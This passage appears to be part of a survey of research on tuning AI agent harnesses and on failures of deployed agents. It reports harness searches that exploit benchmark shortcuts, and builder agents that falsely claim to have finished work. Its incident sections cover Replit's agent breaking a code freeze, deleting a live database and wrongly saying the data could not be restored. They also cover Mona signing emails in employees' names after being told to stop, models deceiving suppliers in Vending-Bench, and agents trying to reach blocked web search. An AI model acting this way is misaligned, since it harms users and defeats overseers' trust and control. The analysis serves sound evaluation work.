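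The search cannot distinguish accidental patterns in the tasks from meaningful ones. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. Of the 35 questions used for the search, 21 included an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. This option was the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods in the study found the pattern. One produced code that matched the option's wording, one produced a skill document that made the option a default, and one produced an instruction for the model to choose it without solving the problem.

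### A gain on one benchmark and a loss on another

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) used Meta-Harness to improve Mini-SWE, a small coding harness, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the model. The search used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of long software jobs, and raised success on them by 2.0 points. On DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks from 91 other repositories, the new harness lowered success from 73.2% to 69.0%.

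The fall combines two effects, because a new harness rescues some runs that used to fail and breaks some that used to succeed. Let p be the success rate of the unchanged harness. The rescue rate r is the share of its failed runs that succeed under the new harness, and the regression rate q is the share of its successful runs that now fail. Failed runs make up 1 − p of the total and successful runs p, so

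net gain = (1 − p)r − pq

This is positive only if

q < [(1 − p) ÷ p] × r

On DeepSWE, Meta-Harness rescued 12.7% of all runs and broke 16.8%. Since p was 73.2%, its rescue rate was 12.7 ÷ 26.8, or about 47% of failures, and its regression rate was 16.8 ÷ 73.2, or about 23%. Even with that rescue rate, the regression rate exceeded its limit of (26.8 ÷ 73.2) × 47%, or about 17%.

With the same two rates, a harness that started at 50% would have gained about 12 points. This helps explain why automatic search can look impressive on a bare harness but fail to improve a good one, which has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break.

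The next table applies the same calculation to all four methods that Xia and colleagues compared, including their own.

| Method | Rescue rate | Highest regression rate without a loss | Actual regression rate | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 47% | 17.3% | 23.0% | 69.0% |
| Self-Harness | 49% | 18.1% | 17.7% | 73.5% |
| RRSI | 43% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 73.5% |
| TransHarness | 48% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 76.4% |

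The methods fixed failing tasks at similar rates and differed mainly in how often they made passing tasks fail. Part of both rates is due to chance, since rerunning an unchanged harness would also turn some failures into passes and about as many passes into failures.

### Interventions that tell the agent to look again

TransHarness starts from a successful run and a failed run of the same task. A language model finds where they diverged and writes an intervention, made up of a trigger and guidance. For example, when a check that the agent wrote for itself passes, the harness might prompt the agent to look for requirements the check doesn't cover.

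A second model reviews each draft of the guidance. In one draft, the agent was told to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The review cited a run in which the agent had rightly left an unrelated failure alone, so the final version told the agent to fix failures caused by the current change and report the others. In the leap-year job, the draft would have sent the agent straight to the date function. The final version is safer, though an agent that adds a failing test might still treat it as a failure caused by its own change.

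Each intervention must then pass two more checks. The first replays its trigger on recorded pairs of runs from other tasks. It rejects an intervention that fires in both runs of at least 90% of the pairs or singles out successful runs more often than failed ones. In the second, another model checks that the runs support the diagnosis and that the guidance doesn't depend on the original task's solution. The guidance may call for a correction only after a failed check or a conflict with an explicit requirement. Xia and colleagues freeze the surviving interventions before testing them on the target benchmark.

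TransHarness raised the score in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark tested, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. That consistency is unlikely to be luck, even though the combinations share models and tasks, but the size of each gain is uncertain. The 3.2-point gain in the table has a 95% confidence interval from −2.4 to 8.8 points, and one of the three repeated runs showed no gain.

One of their control experiments, more informative than the headline score, kept the triggers and the topics of the guidance but replaced the instruction to look again with a fixed correction. The success rate fell to 65.5%, well below the 73.2% of the harness with no interventions. A fixed correction applies the old task's answer to the new task, whereas an instruction to check directs the agent back to the current request.

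### What carries over to unseen tasks

Other researchers have found that harness evolution has little or no benefit on unseen tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing among the resulting versions and 34 for the final test. Average success on the 34 test tasks across three models was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. With so few tasks and only two runs of each, the test could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

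When the agent had no tests to check its work against, evolving the harness did worse than a simpler use of the same computing budget. Letting the agent attempt each task five times and choose its best attempt raised average success from 68.2% to 72.3%, while evolving the harness lowered it to 67.4%. If a harness looks better after such a search, the improvement may come only from making more attempts.

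The search did help in ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without instructions, where the agent rewrote its harness separately for each game while playing it. Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. This shows that fitting a harness closely to a task helps when the task stays the same, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because each harness had to work only in the game it came from.

Prompts can overfit, as code can. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tuned an agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks with GEPA, which rewrites the agent's prompt. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks, and success on the 12 tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When they added ten new tasks, the tuned agent solved 54.5% of the combined set, compared with 56.8% for the untuned agent.

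That difference is a single run out of 44. The effect is clearer on the new tasks alone, where the reported percentages imply 7 successes in 20 runs with the tuned prompt and 10 in 20 without it, though these numbers are small too. The percentages also imply that Meta-Harness succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, so it transferred well here after losing points in the DeepSWE comparison. Its main change was a general one to how the harness detects that a command has finished and handles malformed tool calls. Whether a search overfits seems to depend on which edits it accepts, and probably also on how much the new tasks differ from those used in the search.

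Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi favour a method from their own company, RELAI, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do. The method scored best at every stage, although on the new tasks alone it succeeded in 13 of the 20 runs, one fewer than Meta-Harness.

### Keeping general and specific parts apart

A search could also record which of its edits are specific to one benchmark. In *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), the proposer puts every change into either a general or a benchmark-specific part of the harness. For example, the ability to run code in a container is general, but the choice of container image is benchmark-specific. The proposer can later move components between the two parts. For each task, another model selects which components to use, and on an unfamiliar benchmark it can select only general ones.

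Yu and colleagues moved harnesses between two secure-programming benchmarks, SecRepoBench and BaxBench. A run counts as a success only if the code works and resists an attack.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Original harness | Meta-Harness | Harmony Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench | BaxBench | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| BaxBench | SecRepoBench | 46.7% | 36.7% | 70.0% |

Meta-Harness made the agent worse in both directions, and Harmony Harness made it better. The test sets had only 28 and 30 tasks, so Meta-Harness's 3.6-point loss on BaxBench amounts to about one task. Harmony Harness's gains are much larger. The comparison doesn't show how much of those gains comes from separating general and specific parts, because Harmony Harness also treats security as a goal in its own right and plans a separate workflow for each task.

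When the search optimized only for working code, Meta-Harness raised the security rate on BaxBench by 3.6 points on the tasks used for the search but lowered it by 7.1 points on held-out tasks of an unfamiliar kind. Harmony Harness raised it by 21.4 points on the search tasks and 10.7 points on the held-out tasks. It kept half of its gain, a larger share than any other method in the study, but the loss was still substantial.

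### Overfitting that held-out scores miss

A held-out test can be misleading if its tasks share incidental features with the tasks used for tuning. On LiveMath, one evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that contained the odd option, but only 22 of the other 71. Someone who saw only its overall score of about 60% would take it as a sign of mathematical ability.

Ding and colleagues therefore split the gain on the search tasks into three parts:

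- **Overfitting:** the evolved harness's score minus its score after somebody disables its shortcuts.
- **Extra computation:** the original harness's score with the evolved harness's computing budget, minus its ordinary score.
- **Remainder:** whatever is left of the gain, which is the most that could be a general improvement.

An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and proposes ways to disable them, and a person reviews its proposals. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%.

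The clearest case was ALFWorld, the household simulation, where overfitting accounted for 89% of the gain on average. The evolved harnesses had still generalised by the usual standard, since they did almost as well on the held-out tasks as on the search tasks, and the held-out set included types of chore that the search had never used. In one setting, a harness for a very small Qwen model grew from 66 lines to 503 and reached 100% success without calling the model. It had become an ordinary program with a list of where 47 kinds of object are usually found, fixed patterns for reading the task description, and rules such as using the fridge to cool things.

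The program could handle unseen chores, probably because the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote its prior knowledge of ALFWorld into the harness. Holding tasks out of the search doesn't prevent this if the proposer was exposed to the benchmark elsewhere.

Whether this counts as overfitting depends partly on what the harness is for. For someone who only wants ALFWorld chores done, a short program that never fails is better than a language model. But the program's score is no evidence that the harness would help an agent in a real kitchen, or even in a simulation that worded its tasks differently.

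The remainder isn't evidence of a general improvement either. In two of the SWE-bench settings, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts and no effect of extra computation, so they counted the whole gain as remainder. But both evolved harnesses did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks. Either they contained shortcuts that the audit missed, or the search had selected versions that scored well on its own tasks by chance.

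AI systems also overfit when they build whole agents. *AgentSWE* (2026) gives coding agents a requirement and some visible examples, then tests the agents they build on unseen cases. The strongest builder scored an average of 19.1 when creating agents and 31.6 when editing existing ones. When optimising agents, no builder closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average. The builders tended to fit the visible cases, delivered software that looked complete but didn't work, and claimed to have finished when their own records showed they hadn't. If all the visible examples were repairs, such a builder could easily deliver an agent that only does repairs.

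### One unchanged agent in many environments

These experiments move a tuned harness to new tasks. Another approach is to run a general agent on every benchmark without adapting it. Exgentic, by Bandel and colleagues, compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks in this way. According to Rodionov's summary in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the choice of model explained more of the variation in results than the choice of design among closed models, but design still mattered for a given model. One recurring failure was stopping too early. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a more demanding set-up in which the agent sees the tools of every domain at once and can pick one unrelated to the task.

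Rodionov ran a single agent, built on OpenAI's Codex, on ARC-AGI-3, Terminal-Bench and a set of text-based mazes. He compared two versions that differed in one instruction. He told one to continue until it had completed the task, and the other to stop and report whenever it was unsure. After each report, a script reminded the agent of the goal and had it continue, without any human reply.

The second version scored 1.4 to 7.3 points higher on ARC-AGI-3. It also did better in seven of eight maze comparisons, although Rodionov had developed the instruction only on ARC-AGI-3. On Terminal-Bench, some scores rose slightly and others fell slightly. The second version used more computation in every game comparison, which may explain part of the gain.

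A harness made for ARC-AGI-3 still did better than the general agent. It scored 53.2 against the general agent's 34.9 with GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 97.9 against 91.0 with GPT-5.6-sol at its strongest setting. The specialised harness added a fixed way of organising notes and deciding when to restart, but no extra facts about the games. In these results, using the general agent lowered the score much less with the better model.

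The maze experiment included a direct test of negative transfer. In one condition, the agent solved seven tutorial mazes with the full map on display, then attempted a maze whose inner walls it couldn't see. With GPT-5.5, the tutorials lowered the score in all four comparisons, by 2.4 to 8.5 points. With GPT-5.6-sol, they raised it by about 2 points at one effort setting and had mixed effects at the other. The tutorials may have encouraged the agent to rely on seeing the map, but Rodionov didn't test this. A longer record of earlier work might also distract a model for other reasons.

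### Does the harness or the model matter more?

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran nearly every combination of 19 models and five harnesses on the same 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip, for a total of 84,600 attempts. Each task comes with a folder of realistic files, some outdated or contradictory, and an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement.

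Pass rates differed by 47.9 percentage points between the best and worst models on a typical harness, and by 8.3 points between the best and worst harnesses for a typical model. The gap between models is large mainly because the study included weak ones. Among the five best models, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses. The table shows the pass rates of these five models in per cent.

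| Model | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |

No harness was best for every model. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.6 points in Claude Code but lost to it by 4.7 points in Codex. All three OpenAI models did worst in Anthropic's Claude Code, but none did best in OpenAI's own Codex. If a developer uses a different harness from the one used in a ranking, the top-ranked model could easily be a worse choice than one ranked below it.

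Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, and several co-authors maintain it. OpenClaw's average ranked third of the five, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. A more serious weakness is that GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks.

An agent can do the familiar part of a job and miss the rest. In one task, the user wanted a restaurant that suited everyone's budget, schedule and diet, and asked the agent to name the files it based its choice on. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Of the failures, 518 were solely because the agent didn't name the required files.

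### Designing a test of generalisation

A random split of repair tasks yields only more repairs, so a tester has to hold out whole kinds of solution to see whether an agent notices a different requirement. For the bug-fixing agent, the test might have four groups.

| Tasks in the group | What a low score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The tuning tasks, run again | The search picked a lucky version |
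| New repairs in the same repositories | The harness fits particular bugs |
| Repairs in another programming language | The harness fits one language or its tools |
| Requests for a failing test in the same repositories | The agent still does repairs |

Each group also needs results from the original harness, since requests for a failing test may just be harder.

Xia and colleagues made a partial split of this kind. They labelled tasks with eight kinds of requirement, such as compatibility or security, and identified 16 DeepSWE tasks whose combination of labels did not appear in the source tasks. Success on these rose from 72.9% to 87.5%, accounting for seven of the 11 extra successes in the whole benchmark. This is a good sign for the method, though 16 tasks is a small sample. The labels are also too coarse for the leap-year case, because a request to fix a bug and a request to reproduce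 it could easily receive the same labels.

Testers need repeated runs to tell a real change from chance. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, two runs of the same harness will show about 16% of tasks "rescued" and another 16% "broken". A tester can measure this background level by running the unchanged harness twice.

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two versions of 24 tasks. One version gave the final information from the start, and the other included a correction partway through. In 52 of the 360 pairs, the model succeeded without the correction but failed with it, while in 20 pairs the reverse happened. The imbalance suggests that corrections do harm, but because each version was run only once, the results don't show which of the 72 changes the correction caused.

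Running the same tasks more times can't replace adding more tasks. A benchmark like DeepSWE would need roughly 350 tasks instead of 113 for the confidence interval around a 3.2-point gain like TransHarness's to exclude zero, assuming the gain and the variation stayed the same.

The test conditions need checking too. Rodionov switched off web search but later found that agents had tried to reach it another way in 15 of 8,424 task runs, and he discarded every batch of results that included such an attempt. A fair comparison also gives the original harness the same computing budget as the new one.

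Testers should count rescues and regressions separately for each group of tasks. Suppose 95% of the test tasks are repairs and 5% are requests for a failing test, and the old harness succeeds on 80% of both. A new harness raises success on repairs to 84% but lowers success on requests for a failing test to 20%. The overall score rises by 0.8 points, so a developer who looked only at that number would adopt the new harness.

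## Failures of deployed agents and how their causes are traced

A developer who adopts that harness may first hear about the problem from a maintainer who asked for a failing test and got a fix instead. The developer then has only one bad result and whatever was logged, with no unchanged agent for comparison. Most public accounts of deployed agents failing rely on similarly limited evidence. In each of the three cases below, an agent that suited one role took on a similar role with a different requirement.

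### A helpful assistant in charge of a shop

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers over the office chat. Under its system prompt, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

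The shop lost money. Claudius handed out discount codes to employees who pressed for them, gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee pointed out that it made little sense to offer a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

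Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made Claude too willing to grant requests. An assistant normally has to satisfy the person it is talking to, but a shopkeeper also has to consider the owner, who isn't in the conversation and pays for every discount. The system prompt told Claudius to make a profit, so a missing goal doesn't explain the discounts.

This diagnosis fits the discounts well, but it doesn't explain every other mistake. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. An overly obliging shopkeeper would have ordered it at once. Claudius also kept charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get it free, even after a customer objected. Both mistakes look more like poor business sense. Anthropic also blames missing tools and weak memory,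 and admits that it doesn't know why Claudius claimed for a while to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also rewrote the instructions, improved web search, added software for tracking customers, made the purchase cost of each item always visible, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

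After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop revenue too. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but granted about eight times that many. Anthropic suspects that the shop started making money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them apparently helped more.

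Anthropic still suspects that helpfulness training caused many of the remaining problems. But the model, tools and instructions all changed in the same period, and the customers had grown tired of haggling, so we can't tell from the improvement what caused the original losses. Helpfulness training isn't needed to explain some of the later mistakes. The two agents nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, which many human shopkeepers wouldn't have known either.

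Later reports conflict on how robust the agent became. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated one of these machines into giving away its whole inventory, and that it went bankrupt. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, who by June 2026 doubted that humans could do much better than the machine in Anthropic's office. However, the article gives no sales figures, and Petersson is not a neutral judge.

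Lichtenberg also describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to a similar agent, Vendo. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it did not simply comply with every request. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson's explanation was that the agent does well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

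### A coding agent during a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

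Before the freeze, the agent's job was to make changes. The freeze prohibited them, but the user, project and tools stayed the same, which makes this case much like the leap-year job. The prohibition was explicit, unlike many requirements that agents miss.

It is less clear why the agent broke the code freeze. The instruction may no longer have been in the model's input, or it may have been there and the model acted anyway, perhaps because it interpreted the freeze as not covering the database. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" when queries returned nothing. This explanation is weak evidence because a model's account of an earlier action is newly generated text, not a record of how it chose the action.

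The harness allowed the model's command to reach live data, whatever led the model to issue it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separating them would limit the damage even if the agent kept ignoring freezes, so we couldn't learn why the agent had ignored this one from whether the fix worked.

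### A café without a stove

Andon Labs already had an agent running a shop in San Francisco when it opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. It put Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, in charge of hiring and ordering, while people made the coffee. *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah, put sales at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs, so these figures are weak evidence of Mona's judgement. In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

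The orders are more informative than the accounts. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from Andon Labs about its AI, Mona, which ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling.

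A shop can resell almost anything that arrives intact, but a café can only use supplies that suit its kitchen and menu. Canned tomatoes solve the spoilage problem but don't meet that requirement, which no café owner would think to write down.

Nobody compared Mona with an agent set up only for cafés, so we can't conclude that it was applying a shopkeeper's habits. It may not have known that there was no stove, but that can't explain the suggestion about the oven. Futurism reports that Andon Labs suspected the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* attributes some failures to a gap between digital reasoning and physical reality, but this describes the mistakes more than it explains them.

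PYMNTS also reports that Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. After somebody told it to stop, it did so again under another colleague's name. The right fix depends on whether Mona had lost the instruction, took "stop" to cover only the name it had already used, or ignored the instruction in order to get a faster reply.

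### What failure taxonomies count

Researchers have tried to go beyond individual incidents by reading many session records and sorting the failures into categories. These categories are useful for describing what happened, but most don't identify a cause.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, for systems in which several agents share a job. Experts read 150 records and derived 14 kinds of failure from them. Their labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks. A little over 40% of the failures concerned the system's design or instructions, about a third concerned coordination between agents, and the rest concerned checking the result.

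Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, studied single agents. Three models each attempted ten scenarios involving files, text, spreadsheets and databases, and Roig analysed 30 randomly chosen attempts per model and scenario by hand, or 900 in total. Four patterns recurred:

- The agent acts before looking, for example by guessing a database's structure.
- It replaces something missing with a plausible alternative.
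- Irrelevant data leads it astray.
- Its execution breaks down under load, with malformed tool calls or endless loops.

One of the scenarios tests an unstated requirement. The agent has to create two files in a folder that doesn't exist, and nobody tells it to create the folder first. It can guess that it needs to, check whether the folder exists, or recover from the error message. Mona, however, got no error message when it ordered the eggs, and they were delivered.

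A University of Oxford synthesis of 27 papers covers 19 benchmarks. *Agent Limitations Taxonomy*, a summary of the synthesis, lists six clusters: tool-call errors, failures to plan or satisfy constraints, declining performance over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, unsafe behavior when attacked or given an underspecified task, and flaws in measurement. The number of papers doesn't measure how common each cluster is among deployed agents.

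| Taxonomy | Closest to a mismatch of requirements | Mostly a symptom |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Disobeying the task specification; failing to ask for clarification; not knowing when to stop | Repeating steps; drifting off the task |
| Roig | Replacing something missing with an alternative | Malformed calls; loops |
| *Agent Limitations Taxonomy* | Broken constraints; unsafe conduct when the task is underspecified | Tool-call errors; decline over long tasks |

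Even in the middle column, most categories don't identify the cause of a failure. If the bug-fixing agent repairs the date function when the maintainer wanted a failing test, this would probably count as disobeying the task specification in MAST. The label would be the same if the model ignored the request, if the harness had trimmed the request from the input, or if the control loop would not end until every test passed. A few categories do suggest a mechanism. For example, MAST's "loss of conversation history" is a reason to check what remained in the model's input.

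### Changing one thing at a time

Finding the cause of a failure takes an experiment. The steps below combine designs that researchers have published separately, and the combination is not an established standard. Most of the designs were made for simulations, where restarting a session is easy.

Claudius announced an end to discounts, then agreed to another one. If Anthropic had saved everything the agent could read at that point, along with the state of the stock and the checkout, a tester could restore the session, resend the customer's message 20 times, and count the discounts as a baseline. The tester could then make one change, repeat the runs, and undo it before trying the next.

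| Change | If the discount rate changes | If it hardly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model the item's cost and its own decision to end discounts | The model had lacked something it needed | It had enough information and still agreed |
| Replace the goal of profit with "subsidise snacks for staff" | The agent uses its goal, but may give it too little weight | The goal has little influence on this decision |
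| Remove the records of earlier discounts | The agent was following its own precedents | Those records are not what sustains the habit |
| Run the same model in another harness | The old harness contributed, or the new one compensates | The differences between the harnesses don't matter here |
| Run another model in the same harness | The models' training matters | The cause is in the set-up, or the models share it |

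The first check starts with reading the model's exact input. The profit goal was in the system prompt, but the decision to end discounts was days old, and the shop's full history would not fit in the context window. The decision would be in the input only if Claudius had written it down and looked it up.

Another Andon Labs agent, Luna, seems to have failed for this kind of reason. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after somebody reminded it of the policy it had written. The reminder supplied the missing rule, but it may also have signalled that somebody expected action, so a careful tester would insert the rule without comment. Where the tester inserts it also matters, because in the calendar experiments an instruction to read the documentation worked in the user's message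 but failed in the system prompt.

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested fine-tuned agents by replacing the task. For the same test in the shop, the new goal should clearly justify discounts, so that an agent that reads its goal has a reason to grant more of them. If Claudius already agreed to the discount in all 20 baseline runs, the rate cannot rise, and the tester needs a milder request from the customer.

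Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to reproduce what their retrieved records contain, so Claudius's old discounts could easily lead to new ones. Deleting only the discount records is a cleaner test of this than deleting all the notes, which would also remove Claudius's record of its costs and its plan to end the discount codes. Ideally, the tester would also run a second version that deletes the same amount of unrelated text.

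A change to the harness can fix a failure that the harness did not cause. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would end the losses on metal cubes even if helpfulness training were entirely to blame. Anthropic's rule about researching prices may have worked the same way. To show that a part of the harness caused the discounts, the tester has to remove that part and leave the rest in place.

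Tracing the cause of the Replit deletion requires two separate tests. One is to run the agent on a disposable copy of the project, with and without the freeze instruction, to see whether the instruction affects what the agent tries to do. The other is to check the permissions, which determine whether the command could reach live data. An engineer can do this without running a model.

Swapping the model is the easiest step to find in published results. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gave each model $500 to run a simulated vending machine for a year, and repeated the test six times per model. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Opus 5.5 made less than its predecessor, Opus 5, which made $11,182, so a newer model does not always do better.

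None of the three had Claudius's reported weakness of being too nice. All of them deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. In pursuing their stated goal of profit, they broke the unstated requirement to deal honestly. Simulated suppliers differ from colleagues asking for a discount, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's diagnosis of the older model, but it suggests developers shouldn't assume that today's shop agents will also err by being too nice.

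Swapping one company's model for another's changes almost everything about the training. Roig makes a narrower comparison between DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, which have the same architecture but different later training, and attributes V3.1's higher scores to reinforcement learning. Testing Anthropic's hypothesis would require an even narrower comparison, between copies of Sonnet 3.7 with and without the helpfulness training, which only Anthropic could run.

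Twenty runs of each version also give only a rough estimate of the effect. If 16 of 20 baseline runs end in a discount and only 10 of 20 do after the old records are removed, the drop is 30 points, but its 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 58 points. For a drop from 80% to 70%, the tester would need roughly 140 runs of each version before the interval excluded zero.

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes when either one is enough to produce the failure. Suppose that Claudius gives a discount if its notes contain earlier discounts or if the customer pleads. When both are present, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the tester wrongly rules out both. Testing all four combinations would show that either one is enough, but it takes more runs.

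### What case reports cannot show

None of the three cases comes with a base rate. Estimating how often coding agents break a freeze would require knowing how many freezes they respected, and nobody writes those up. Roig's random sample does have a known total number of attempts, but they are benchmark attempts, and there are few for any one scenario. A failure that never appears in a model's 30 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 10%.

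Selection makes the published failures unrepresentative. At the Stockholm café, the baristas displayed Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. According to PYMNTS, it held 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. Sensible orders were presumably left off the shelf. The café also passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities, which is less newsworthy. In Project Vend, the customers were Anthropic employees who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave, so it probably lost more money than it would have with ordinary customers.

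Publishing every result from a fixed group avoids part of this problem. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real online businesses that AI models devised and ran. Together they made 12 sales, and all 15 lost money, between $18 and $503 each. The complete list makes it possible to calculate a failure rate, but new businesses often lose money at first. Without a comparison group of people who started with the same budget and time, we can't attribute the losses to the agents.

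Incident records can give very little detail about what caused a failure. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, attributes Luna's attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan to "system errors". That phrase could equally describe a wrong address in a form, a faulty search tool or a mistake by the model. Counting such entries would measure press coverage at least as much as agents' behaviour.

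An agent's own notes can't replace missing records. Vendo recorded purchases it hadn't made, and Claudius's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Agents in the calendar experiments also reported success after nearly every failure. To trace a failure later, a developer needs the harness to save the full input to every model call, the raw result of every tool call, the contents of memory at the time, and the versions of the model and the harness. Without the full input, the developer can't make even the first check, which is whether the model's input included the freeze, the missing stove or the end of discounts when it acted.

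## Studies of which agent design suits which task

After tracing a failure, a developer may decide that the agent needs a different design, such as several agents that share the work, or code that sets the order of the steps. MAST catalogues how teams of agents fail, but it can't show whether a single agent would have done better. Finding that out requires running different designs on the same tasks.

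### From fixed workflows to teams

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps and calls the model at set points. For the leap-year job, the code could prompt the model for a test, run it on the unrepaired function, and accept it only if the test fails. An agent chooses its own next step, which suits jobs whose steps nobody can list in advance. Anthropic recommends starting with the simplest design that might work, often a single model call, and adding complexity only when it improves results.

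Routing, one type of workflow, is directly relevant to negative transfer. A first step sorts the requests and sends each kind to its own prompt and tools. Anthropic's reason for separating them is that tuning for one kind of input can hurt performance on others. With a router, a developer could tune the repair prompt without changing the reproduction prompt. But the router still has to tell the two requests apart, and one that relied on text similarity would easily confuse them.

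*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. It did not test fixed workflows, which the table includes for contrast.

| Design | Who exchanges messages | How the result comes together |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Code passes text between model calls | Code decides |
| Single agent | Nobody | One agent does everything, with one continuous record |
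| Independent team | Nobody, until the end | A last step joins the answers without comparing them |
| Centralised team | Each agent and an orchestrator | The orchestrator assigns, checks and combines the work |
| Decentralised team | Every agent and every other | The agents debate and settle on an answer |
| Hybrid team | As in a centralised team, plus some direct messages | The orchestrator combines the work |

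### The scaling study

The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarised an earlier version in January, which had 180. The newer version adds two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and all are now old. The best were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most teams had three working agents.

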